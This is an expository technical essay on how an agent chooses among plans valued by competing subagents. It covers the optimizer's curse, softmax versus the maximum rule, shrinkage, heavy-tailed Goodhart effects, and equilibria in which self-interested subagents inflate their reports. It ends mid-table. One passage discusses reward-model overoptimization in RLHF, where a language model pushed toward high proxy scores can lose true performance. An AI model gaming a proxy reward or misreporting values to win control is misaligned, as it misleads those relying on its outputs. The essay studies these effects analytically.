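# Choosing the Highest-Valued Plan Among Competing Subagents: Overestimation, Incentives and Softer Rules

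## How an agent chooses among plans that its parts have valued

Many accounts of minds and organisations treat one agent as a collection of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is a well-known account of human thought in these terms. The same picture fits a company whose divisions compete for one budget, or a planning program whose modules each propose a course of action. A subagent is a part, with its own estimates or aims, that proposes plans to the larger agent. A plan is a course of action, of one or more steps, that the whole agent could carry out. The agent can usually follow only one plan at a time, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

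A plan's true value is the average reward it would yield if the agent carried it out. A subagent's report is the value it states for the plan, which may differ from the true value or from what the subagent believes. The agent has to act before it knows any true value, so it chooses based on the reports.

The obvious way to use the reports is the maximum rule (argmax, in mathematical notation), which carries out the plan with the highest report. If every report is correct, no rule does better. If the reports contain errors, the winning one tends to exceed the true value of its plan. Some of this excess comes from honest mistakes. Subagents err in both directions, and plans overestimated by chance win more often than the rest, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Subagents that want control of the agent can add to the excess by reporting higher values than they believe.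 Correcting for the optimizer's curse does not always correct for this exaggeration.

### Softmax

A soft rule chooses each plan with a probability that rises smoothly with its report. The standard case is softmax:

pᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the report for plan i, pᵢ is the probability that the agent carries out that plan, and the sum runs over all the plans on offer. The parameter β is the sharpness. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the rule approaches the maximum rule. The probabilities depend only on differences between reports, so adding the same amount to every report changes nothing. Raising a single report by d multiplies that plan's odds of selection by exp(βd). The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. At β = 10, the rule favors higher-valued plans only mildly when values differ by a few hundredths, but it is close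 to deterministic when they differ by whole units.

For any finite β, softmax also has full support, meaning that the agent has some chance of carrying out each available plan. Under the maximum rule, the agent never tries the losing plans and so never learns what they would have yielded, which complicates any scheme that checks reports against outcomes.

### Combining reports and choosing plans

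Softmax and the maximum rule both require a single value for each plan. If several subagents value the same plan, the agent must first combine their reports, which it can do by taking the highest, the mean or the median. This step is easy to confuse with choosing a plan, because "taking the maximum" can describe either.

Suppose three subagents report values of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 for one plan, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.62 for a rival. An agent that combines reports by taking the highest compares 0.52 with 0.62 and picks the rival. Combining by the mean (0.50 against 0.49) or the median (0.50 against 0.45) favours the original plan. If the rival's highest report rises from 0.62 to 0.80, its mean rises to 0.55 and the mean favours it too, but its median stays at 0.45. The agent used the maximum rule to choose between plans throughout, so for the same reports, the results differed only because of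 how it combined them. An agent could also combine reports by taking the highest and then choose between plans by softmax.

### Ngo's suggestion

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo sketched a theory he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate. He counts any roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals as a subagent, and he wants the rules between subagents to be incentive-compatible, so that each does best by reporting truthfully. To explain how the agent acts, he starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. He says he is confused about how active inference selects plans, but he strongly suspects that its method is not incentive-compatible, because picking the single plan with the highest value involves a discontinuity that seems to reward subagents for overestimating their own plans. As a remedy, he points to an auction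 in which subagents bid for the right to act.

The suggestion combines the claim that active inference picks the single best plan with the claim that the jump is what rewards overestimation. Either claim can be false even if the other is true.

### How active inference selects a plan

An active inference agent has a model of its environment and expresses its preferences as a probability distribution over states or observations. A plan, called a "policy", is a sequence of future actions. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, written G, where lower is better. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a synthesis of the discrete-time theory, G is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the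 state of the world. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) also subtracts novelty terms, which favour policies from which the agent would learn about its own model.

The score is therefore broader than expected reward. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) gives the example of a maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other. The agent does not know which arm is which and cannot leave an arm once it enters. A cue elsewhere in the maze yields no reward but shows with certainty which arm has the reward. A policy that visits the cue before an arm gets credit for the information as well as for the reward it makes likely. In the terms used here, −G corresponds to a subagent's report, so a subagent that wanted to oversell its plan would understate G.

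The formulations agree on how to turn scores into probabilities. The agent's distribution over policies is a softmax of −G, sometimes with extra terms for habits or for how well a policy explains past observations. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), a policy gains probability to the extent that it minimises both free energy, which measures fit to past observations, and expected free energy. A precision parameter plays the same role as β. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), an agent with high precision will most likely follow the policy with the lowest G, while one with very low precision explores more or less at random.

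The papers differ in how the agent finally commits to an action. The agent that van Oostrum and colleagues describe draws a policy at random from the softmax distribution, performs its first action, discards the rest and draws again at the next time step. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, which models how neurons might represent a sequence of moves, also samples planned actions from that distribution. The agent in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* instead adds up, for each possible next action, the probabilities of all the policies that begin with it, and takes the action with the largest total. *Federated inference and belief sharing* also has the agent select the most likely action. The rule "can take many forms", according to *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, which lists choosing the most probable policy, sampling a policy and summing the probabilities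 for each action, and uses the last in its own simulations.

So Ngo's description fits some versions and not others. The standard formulation applies a softmax to policies, but picking the most probable action at the end can undo the softening. If every policy starts with a different action, the most probable action is the one whose policy has the lowest G, as under the maximum rule. Summing the policies' probabilities makes a difference only when some policies share a first action. If one policy has probability 0.40 and starts by going left, while two others have 0.30 each and start by going right, the agent goes right, even though the best single policy goes left. The jump remains in that case, because a small change in the scores can alter which total is larger and so switch the action.

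Two details complicate the comparison with β. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, the agent infers precision as it goes, and becomes more confident in selecting policies when expected free energy is low. A subagent that could make its own plan look outstanding might then improve its own score and also make the rule favor the best-scoring plans more strongly. The larger complication is that in the standard theory no part of the agent has an incentive to exaggerate, because one model computes every G and no part gains when a particular policy wins. That incentive arises only when parts with their own aims supply the scores, which is the modification Ngo has in mind.

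Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, come closest to building such a composite. They simulated groups of 4, 8, 16 and 100 active inference agents that together played a three-armed bandit, a game whose arms paid out with fixed probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Each member already knew the odds and chose an arm by softmax, and an aggregator turned these choices into one group action. The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the group's behaviour, as if the group were a single agent, to estimate its sharpness.

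When all members had the same sharpness and the aggregator picked arms in proportion to their votes, the group had that sharpness too. When the aggregator always took the arm with the most votes, the group's sharpness rose much faster than its members', and faster still in larger groups, until behaviour was so nearly deterministic that the estimates stopped being informative. Giving the members conflicting preferences made the group far more random. These results concern votes, not stated values, and no member could gain by misrepresenting itself. They still show that soft choices by the members do not make the whole agent soft if the aggregator always takes the arm with the most votes.

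### Three plans

Suppose plans A, B and C have true values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, and each plan has its own subagent that reports its value. The reports for A and C are correct. The table shows what happens under each rule as the report for B rises from its correct level, with the sharpness of softmax set at 10.

| Report for B | Chance of B, maximum rule | Chance of B, softmax | Expected true value, maximum rule | Expected true value, softmax |
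|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.450 | 0.461 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.450 | 0.451 |

Under the maximum rule, increasing the report for B from 0.45 to 0.55 raises B's chance of being chosen from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value the agent gets by 0.05. Under softmax, the same increase raises B's chance from about 0.35 to 0.59 and lowers the agent's expected true value from about 0.467 to 0.461. The loss is small partly because B's added probability comes from C, which is worse than B, as well as from A.

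When every report is correct, this protection lowers the expected value by 0.033 compared with the maximum rule, and nearly half of that loss comes from the 8% of cases in which softmax with β = 10 picks C. On these numbers, B's report would have to be 0.55 in roughly three out of four decisions for softmax to do better on average. Raising β reduces both the loss and the protection. At β = 30, the expected value is 0.490 when the reports are correct and 0.459 when B's is 0.55, while the chance of picking B rises from 0.18 to 0.82.

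In the middle rows, raising B's report from 0.45 to 0.49 changes nothing under the maximum rule, because A still wins, but it adds nine or ten percentage points to B's chance under softmax. Smoothing the rule removes the discontinuity Ngo discusses, but a subagent that wants its plan carried out still gains from overstating, and now it gains from small overstatements as well as large ones. The last row shows that a subagent free to report any number can bring softmax's result very close to that of the maximum rule.

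### Error, inflation and what a subagent gets paid for

The table leaves open why B's report is too high. Honest error is a gap between report and true value that comes from noise, with no intent behind it. Inflation is the amount by which a subagent deliberately reports more than it believes. The total gap is the sum of the two:

report − true value = (belief − true value) + (report − belief)

If B's subagent sincerely believes 0.55, the whole gap of 0.10 is honest error. If it believes 0.45, the whole gap is inflation, and if it believes 0.48, error accounts for 0.03 and inflation for 0.07. The choice rule uses only the report, so the agent's loss on this decision is the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Better data or discounting high estimates should reduce the damage from honest error, but a subagent that inflates can anticipate the discount and raise its report to offset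 it.

Whether a subagent has any reason to inflate depends on what it is rewarded for, not only on the choice rule. Ngo worries about a subagent that benefits whenever the agent carries out the subagent's plan, as a division head may benefit from a bigger budget however the project turns out. For such a subagent, each row of the table is at least as good as the one above it under either rule.

A subagent might instead be rewarded for accuracy. A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast against what then happened, and it is proper if honesty maximises the forecaster's expected score. One example is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and the reward that the plan then yields. If the agent carries out B, reporting 0.55 instead of an honest 0.45 raises the subagent's expected penalty by 0.01, with no offsetting gain. Under the maximum rule, however, B loses to A if the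 subagent honestly reports 0.45, so there is no outcome to score the report against. A subagent that cares about control as well as accuracy may also still report 0.55 and accept the penalty.

A subagent could also receive the reward its plan earns minus the value it reported, which serves as its bid for the right to act. If plan B earns 0.45 on average, bidding 0.55 for it wins under the maximum rule but loses the subagent 0.10 on average each time. A subagent that correctly believes B is worth 0.45 therefore has no reason to bid more than that, even though B's probability of being chosen still jumps from zero to one as its bid passes A's.

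## Theory: how much the chosen plan is overvalued when every subagent is honest

Suppose every subagent reports exactly what it believes, and its beliefs are right on average, meaning that its errors would cancel out if it valued the same plan many times from fresh evidence. Under the maximum rule, the winning report is still too high on average because of the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and described it for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It is closely related to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction.

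### Where the excess comes from

Let μ be a plan's true value and r its report. Call the plan with the highest report W, for winner, and the plan with the highest true value T. They may be the same plan. Then

r(W) − μ(W) ≥ r(W) − μ(T) ≥ r(T) − μ(T)

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than T, and the right one because no plan has a higher report than W. Errors do not affect which plan is truly best, so r(T) − μ(T) averages zero. The winner's excess, r(W) − μ(W), therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if another plan has any chance of outscoring T. The proof is from *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The middle term also shows that the winning report exceeds, on average, even the true value of the best plan.

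The size of the excess depends on how many plans compete. If all the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the plan with the highest error wins. The average excess is then 0.56σ for two plans, 0.85σ for three, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten. Each additional plan adds less, and the excess reaches about 2σ at thirty plans.

In this setting, the chosen plan is overvalued most when all plans have the same true value, because estimation error alone then decides which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler also simulated three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors of standard deviation 1. The average excess shrinks as Δ grows, but much more slowly than they first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a mistake in the simulation and raises the average excess from 0.22 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ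 = 2. In the corrected results, the best plan is chosen 73% of the time at Δ = 1 and 92% of the time at Δ = 2.

Errors that all the reports share matter less. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop one oil field. If every estimate relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a mistake in that guess raises or lowers all the estimates together and has little effect on which option wins. If the plans have equal true values and normal errors with correlation ρ between any two plans, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with ten plans and a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.09σ instead of 1.54σ. Subagents that draw on one common model of the world should produce a smaller excess than subagents that each gather their own evidence, if their individual errors are equally large.

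### Shrinking the reports

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a report as noisy evidence about a plan's value. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of plans of this kind, and updates it with the reports. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected true value of a plan with report r is

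m + k(r − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This method, called shrinkage, pulls each report towards the prior mean. The pull is strong when errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. With m = 0.40 and τ = σ = 0.10, k is one half, and a report of 0.60 shrinks to 0.50.

The formula needs no term for the number of plans or for the fact that this one won. The shrunk estimate is the average true value over all the cases in which the agent would see these reports. The agent chooses using only the reports, so its choice adds no information about the plan. So if the prior and the error model are right, the shrunk estimate of the chosen plan is correct on average under any choice rule.

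That condition is the weak point, and Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get these distributions. It could estimate them from many similar decisions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the randomised experiments in which Meta tests changes to its products. Meta launches the changes that tested best, so their measured effects tend to be too high. The method fits the prior to the data and adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, so it depends less on the prior being right. In simulations and on Meta's own experiments, it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. An agent can't do this for a kind of plan it has never tried, because it has no record of similar decisions.

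### Whether the agent picks the wrong plan

A plan can be overvalued and still be a good choice. If every plan has the same normal prior and the same normal error distribution, shrinkage adjusts every report by the same formula and leaves their order unchanged. The plan with the highest report then also has the highest expected true value, and no rule based only on the reports can do better on average than the maximum rule. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), noting that an optimizer may decide well and still be too optimistic about what the decisions are worth.

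Suppose ten plans have true values that vary as much as the errors do (τ = σ). On average, the winning report is 1.09σ too high, but the winning plan is also 1.09σ better than the average plan. This overestimate is largest when all the true values are equal, in which case it doesn't matter which plan is chosen.

The overestimate does harm when the agent uses the winning report for something other than ranking plans, such as setting a budget or deciding whether to act at all. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, for randomised experiments, the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the winner or the smallest loss from choosing it.

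Gelman's example is a decision tree with further choices on some branches. Suppose plan X is worth exactly 0.50, while plan Y leads to a later choice among ten options that are each worth 0.40. Y's subagent estimates each option with an independent error of standard deviation 0.10 and values Y at the highest of the ten estimates. It sincerely reports about 0.55 on average, and Y beats X 82% of the time despite being worth 0.10 less. This gives plans that leave many choices open an advantage over simple ones. The same process causes overestimates in Q-learning, a standard method by which programs learn the values of actions.

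Unequal noise also leads to wrong choices. Suppose plan A is worth 0.5 and its subagent knows this exactly. Plan B is worth 0.4, and its subagent reports that value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2. B wins when its error exceeds 0.1, or half a standard deviation, which happens about 31% of the time. In those cases the agent expects 0.63 on average but gets 0.4, when plan A would have given it 0.5.

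Adding more noisy plans makes this worse. If nine plans like B compete with A and their errors are independent, at least one of them outscores A 96% of the time. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, gave a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. Nine others held 45 coins each, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and ranged from 36 to 60. Anyone who picked the box with the highest label got 45 coins instead of 50.

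Shrinkage can prevent such mistakes because it discounts noisy reports more than precise ones. Suppose the agent's prior for plans like B has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then k is 0.2, and B's reported value must exceed 0.9 before its shrunk value passes 0.5. If B's true value is 0.4, this happens 0.6% of the time. But if the prior mean is 0.5, any report above 0.5 shrinks to a value still above 0.5. The agent then makes the same choices as it would without shrinkage, though it expects less from them.

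### What softmax does to honest errors

Under softmax, the agent's average excess is the error in each report, weighted by the probability that the agent chooses that plan. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal variables, gives its size. If ε is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then for any well-behaved smooth function g, the average of ε·g(ε) equals σ² times the average slope of g. Here g is the plan's probability pᵢ, which rises with the plan's own report at the rate βpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the errors are independent, adding up over the plans gives

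average excess = E[Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − μᵢ)] = σ²β · E[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = σ²β · E[1 − Σ pᵢ²]

The term 1 − Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two independent draws from the softmax distribution pick different plans. At β = 0 the excess is zero, because the agent ignores the reports. As β grows, the two draws pick the same plan more often, and the excess approaches its value under the maximum rule.

For two equally good plans and β = 1/σ, the formula gives 0.36σ, compared with 0.56σ under the maximum rule. But softmax can also have the larger excess. If one plan is better than the other by 3σ, the maximum rule almost always picks it regardless of the errors, so the excess is only 0.06σ. With the same β, the errors still affect softmax's probabilities, so its excess is 0.14σ. Softmax also picks the worse plan 9% of the time, compared with 2% under the maximum rule.

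One advantage of softmax is that an agent that knows σ can correct its expectations without a prior. It calculates σ²β(1 − Σ pᵢ²) from the reports and subtracts the result from what it expects to get. For reports of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30 with β = 10 and σ = 0.1, the correction is about 0.054. This calculation doesn't work for the maximum rule, because its probabilities have a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is infinite.

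In *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021) get around the jump by estimating how the best attainable total would change if the data were slightly noisier. They use this estimate to correct the total. In one of their examples, 14 of 100 possible projects are worth 1 each and the rest are worth −1, and the decision-maker has three noisy measurements of each. Accepting every project with a positive average measurement appears to yield 18.36 on average but really yields 2.97. Their correction gives 2.95. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets some measurements aside to test the choice, gives −1.86, making the policy look worse than accepting nothing. They also report that corrections that vary smoothly with the data tend to do better than ones that jump.

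Against this advantage stands the value that softmax gives up by sometimes choosing plans with lower reports. With n plans, the average report of the chosen plan satisfies

Σ pᵢrᵢ ≥ max rᵢ − log(n)/β

Under softmax, the average report is at most log(n)/β below the highest report, because softmax maximises the average report plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures randomness, and runs from 0 when one plan is certain to be chosen to log(n) when all n plans are equally likely. Always choosing the top plan would score max rᵢ on this objective. Softmax scores at least as much, and at most log(n)/β of its score comes from entropy. For ten plans, the gap between the average and highest reports is therefore at most 0.23 at β = 10 and 0.023 at β = 100.

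Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, prove that this trade-off is close to the best possible. For a given limit on the average loss of reported value, no rule can reduce sensitivity to changes in the reports by more than a constant factor, where sensitivity is how far the ratios between probabilities can move. They also construct a piecewise linear rule that never picks a plan whose report is more than a set distance below the top. That rule therefore lacks full support, and it is smooth only in a weaker sense.

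The bound applies to reported value, which is partly noise. When all the plans have the same normal prior and normal error distribution, a fraction k of any reported value that softmax gives up is real and the rest is error. If k is one half and softmax gives up 0.10 in reported value, the agent loses 0.05 in true value and reduces the excess by 0.05. Shrinkage would remove the whole excess without losing any true value, so it corrects for honest error better than softmax on raw reports if the agent has a reasonable prior.

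It handles unequal noise no better. The table uses plans A and B again, worth 0.5 and 0.4, with noise only in B's report. The last column shows how far, on average, the agent's estimate of its chosen plan exceeds that plan's true value.

| Rule | Chance of choosing B | Expected true value | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rule, raw reports | 31% | 0.469 | 0.070 |
| Softmax with β = 10, raw reports | 35% | 0.465 | 0.056 |
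| Maximum rule, B shrunk towards 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| Maximum rule, B shrunk towards 0.5 | 31% | 0.469 | 0.039 |

Softmax treats a report of 0.6 the same way whether its error is likely to be small or large, so it cannot favour the plan that the agent knows more about. The third row makes shrinkage look better than it is, because the prior mean happens to equal B's true value. Softmax could still help an agent that lacks a prior, because it sometimes chooses plans with low reports, and the agent can learn from their outcomes how noisy its subagents are.

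### A limit for any choice rule

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the average excess for every way of choosing, including procedures too complicated to write down. They had in mind scientists who look through a dataset and report its most striking result. In the terms used here, if each report's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

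|average excess| ≤ σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the reports and the choice. It measures how much an observer who knew the reports would learn about which plan the agent chooses. If the agent ignores the reports, I is zero and so is the average excess. Under the maximum rule with n equally good plans, the reports settle the choice completely and I = log(n). The limit for ten plans is then 2.15σ, somewhat above the actual 1.54σ, and the two come proportionally closer as n grows.

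The excess can thus be small for several reasons. If one plan is clearly better than the rest, the errors rarely change which plan the agent picks. In Russo and Zou's simulation of 1,000 estimates, only one of which had a real effect behind it, the excess fell as that effect grew. Selecting on grounds unrelated to the errors also adds no excess. For example, an agent could discard the plans that take too long before comparing the others, provided a plan's length is unrelated to the error in its report. It could also use one group of subagents to choose a plan and another group, with independent errors, to value it. The second group's report for the chosen plan would be correct on average.

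Randomness also lowers I. If the agent picks at random among the five highest of ten reports, the limit drops from 2.15σ to 1.18σ. Russo and Zou also tested a softmax-type rule that picked 100 options from a pool of 1,000 with a real effect and 100,000 with none. It always produced less excess than taking the top 100. Both methods mostly picked options with no effect when the real effects were weak, and both were nearly always right when the effects were strong. In between, the softmax-type rule was clearly less accurate. An agent that chooses at random also has a small excess, so a small excess shows that an agent's expectations are realistic but not that it chooses well.

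### Heavy tails, and errors linked to value

Most of these results assume that errors are normal, or at least that they are very rarely many times their usual size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. With heavy-tailed errors, the excess can grow much faster with the number of plans, n. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2016) extends Russo and Zou's approach to this case. If averages of powers of the error are finite only up to the power q, where q is at least 2, the excess can grow roughly like n^(1/q). With q = 3, going from 10 to 10,000 plans multiplies n^(1/q) by ten, while the √(2 log n) limit for normal errors doubles.

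Heavy-tailed errors can also make the choice itself worthless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers selecting only plans whose report exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. It assumes that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected plans also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the expected true value falls back to the average of all plans, because a very high report almost always comes from an enormous error.

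A small share of gross errors can make the maximum rule do no better than choosing at random. As a rough example, suppose 1,000 plans have true values with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Ordinary errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1, but one report in a hundred instead has a gross error anywhere between −10 and 10. Without the gross errors, the maximum rule would pick a plan worth about 0.73 on average. With them, a grossly overestimated plan wins about 99% of the time, and the average falls to 0.50.

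In this example the plan with the highest report is no longer the best choice, even though every plan has the same prior and error distribution. A report of 0.7 probably reflects a good plan with an ordinary error, and shrinks to about 0.6. A report of 5 is almost certainly a gross error, so the agent should ignore it and use the prior mean of 0.5. Shrinkage still works if the agent's model of the errors includes the rare large ones, but not otherwise. With the simple formula and a constant k, the agent would shrink the report of 5 to 2.75 and pick that plan. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) describes a related reversal, in which a candidate with a higher estimate is not necessarily more likely to belong in the top group when the noise level of each estimate is unknown.

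Softmax offers no protection either. At β = 10, it is e⁴⁵ times as likely to pick a plan with a report of 5 as one with a report of 0.5, so it picks the gross errors just as the maximum rule does. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human ratings. To limit the damage from errors in the scores, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the trained model and the original. Softmax maximises an objective of the same form, the average report minus 1/β times the KL divergence from a uniformly random choice.

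Kwa and colleagues show that if scores are heavy-tailed under the original behaviour, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence from that behaviour arbitrarily close to zero. It does so by moving a tiny amount of probability to outputs with enormous scores. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original behaviour gains almost no true value.

The researchers then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked close to normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, though sampling can miss rare extremes. Yet earlier experiments had found that pushing such scores too high made true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were not independent of true value.

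The reassuring result for light tails can fail when errors depend on true values. In an example adapted from their paper, true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all other plans have no error. Each report is right on average, but nearly all the extremely high reports come from the mediocre plans, so the expected value of a plan with such a report never exceeds 1.

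*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers the case where value and error are jointly normal and correlated. If a is the variance of true values, b the variance of errors and c their covariance, each extra unit of report adds (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) units of expected true value. With c = 0, this is the shrinkage factor k. The paper assumes that true values vary more than errors, which keeps the ratio positive. When errors vary more, the ratio can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of report lowers expected true value by a quarter of a unit, so the maximum rule picks the plan with the lowest expected value. Honest subagents could produce this pattern if those with the worst plans were also the worst at judging them. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed example in which worse plans tend to have larger errors, and the value of the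 selected plans falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of the law, to distinguish it from the weak form, in which further selection is merely useless.

Kwa and colleagues mention a ceiling on reports as one way to limit the damage from extreme errors. A ceiling is not enough for the maximum rule. With a ceiling of 1 in the example of 1,000 plans, the grossly overestimated plans tie for first place, so the rule still picks one of them. Softmax with β = 10 picks one of them only about a fifth of the time, because the ceiling limits their odds, and the expected true value of its choice rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. A ceiling also has a drawback where true values are themselves heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading program whose rewards are capped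 beyond some level of profit or loss has no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

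## Theory: what a subagent gains by overstating when it wants its plan chosen

Suppose a subagent receives a prize b whenever the agent carries out its plan, and never faces a penalty for its report. Its expected payoff is b times its plan's chance of selection. Under any rule in which a higher report always raises that chance, the subagent always gains by raising its report, so it overstates without limit.

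Softmax is such a rule, because a higher report always raises a plan's chance p of being chosen, at a rate of βp(1 − p). Under the maximum rule, a subagent gains nothing by raising a report that is sure to be the highest, but it can't be sure of that when its rivals can inflate their reports too. If the agent caps reports at 1, every subagent reports 1 under either rule and the agent has to pick at random. With plans A, B and C worth 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, the agent then gets 0.417 on average, compared with 0.467 under softmax with β = 10 and honest reports.

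Smoothing alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it makes the gain from a small exaggeration small, which matters once exaggerating has a downside for the subagent.

### When exaggeration has a cost

Let x be a subagent's inflation, and suppose the subagent pays a penalty κx². The agent cannot observe beliefs, so this is not a fine it could simply impose. The penalty stands for whatever makes large exaggerations harder than small ones, such as the work of building a case for them or the risk of exposure. The subagent's expected payoff is

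bp − κx²

Under softmax, a little more inflation adds bβp(1 − p) to the first term and 2κx to the penalty. The subagent stops where the two are equal, at

x = bβp(1 − p) / (2κ)

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, inflation is at most bβ/(8κ). Two subagents with equally good plans each have p = 1/2 and inflate by this maximum. With b = κ = 1 and β = 2, each overstates by 0.25.

The maximum rule has no such stable point. If two subagents with equally good plans inflate by the same amount, either can win outright by inflating slightly more. If one inflates more than the other, it can reduce its penalty by dropping to just above its rival. Once the penalty for staying ahead reaches b, a subagent would rather report honestly and lose, and its rival then doesn't need to inflate much either. The only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, is for both to randomise how much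 they inflate.

To find it, let F(x) be the probability that a subagent inflates by x or less. Its rival wins with probability F(x) when it inflates by x, so its payoff is bF(x) − κx². A subagent randomises only among choices that pay equally well, and inflating by zero pays zero here, so

F(x) = κx²/b, for x between 0 and √(b/κ)

The mean of this distribution is (2/3)√(b/κ), or 0.67 when b = κ = 1. The table uses those values to compare the rules when two plans are equally good.

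| Rule | Inflation by each subagent | Penalty paid by each |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Softmax, β = 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Softmax, β = 5.4 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Maximum rule | 0.67 on average | 0.50 on average |

Under the maximum rule, the two subagents' penalties add up to the whole prize, and neither gains anything from the competition. Softmax leads to much smaller penalties at low β, but this advantage disappears as β rises, and at β = 5.4 the subagents overstate slightly more than under the maximum rule.

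Soon after that, at β ≈ 5.5, the softmax equilibrium breaks down. Inflating by x = β/8 is still better than inflating by slightly more or less, but it is no longer the best choice overall, because the penalty grows with β² while each subagent's expected share of the prize stays at one half. At β = 5.5, a subagent that matches its rival's inflation of 0.69 keeps less than 0.03 after the penalty. It does at least as well by inflating by only 0.10 and winning about 4% of the time. Its rival could then win with less inflation, which would give the first subagent a reason to inflate more again, so beyond this point the subagents have to randomise under softmax as well. For other values of b and κ, the limit is at β ≈ 5.5√(κ/b).

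Doubling the prize b doubles inflation under softmax but raises it by only 41% under the maximum rule, so softmax helps most when the prize is small relative to the penalty for exaggerating.

With more subagents, the winner under the maximum rule inflates its report far more than the average subagent does. If ten equally good plans compete with b = κ = 1, mean inflation falls to 0.18 because most subagents exaggerate little, but the subagent that exaggerates most wins, and its inflation averages 0.69. Under softmax with β = 2, all ten inflate by 0.09, so the chosen plan's report is 0.09 too high regardless of which plan is chosen. An agent that knows b and κ can subtract this amount from its expectations without changing its choice.

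But a β of 2 is very soft when values lie between 0 and 1. Even when one plan is better than another by 0.5, softmax picks the better one only 73% of the time.

### When inflation changes the choice

If every subagent inflates by the same amount, the ranking of the plans and their softmax probabilities don't change. Two subagents with the same b and κ inflate equally even if one plan is better than the other, because the plans' probabilities of being chosen add up to one, which makes p(1 − p) the same for both.

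With three or more subagents, the amounts differ, but in a fairly harmless way. If two plans have chances p₁ and p₂, the difference between their subagents' inflation is proportional to

p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − p₁ − p₂)

The second factor is never negative, so the subagent with the better chance inflates its report at least as much as the other does. This widens the gap between reports, which has the same effect as raising β. Unequal prizes do more damage, as the table shows for plans A, B and C with β = 10 and κ = 1.

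| Case | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
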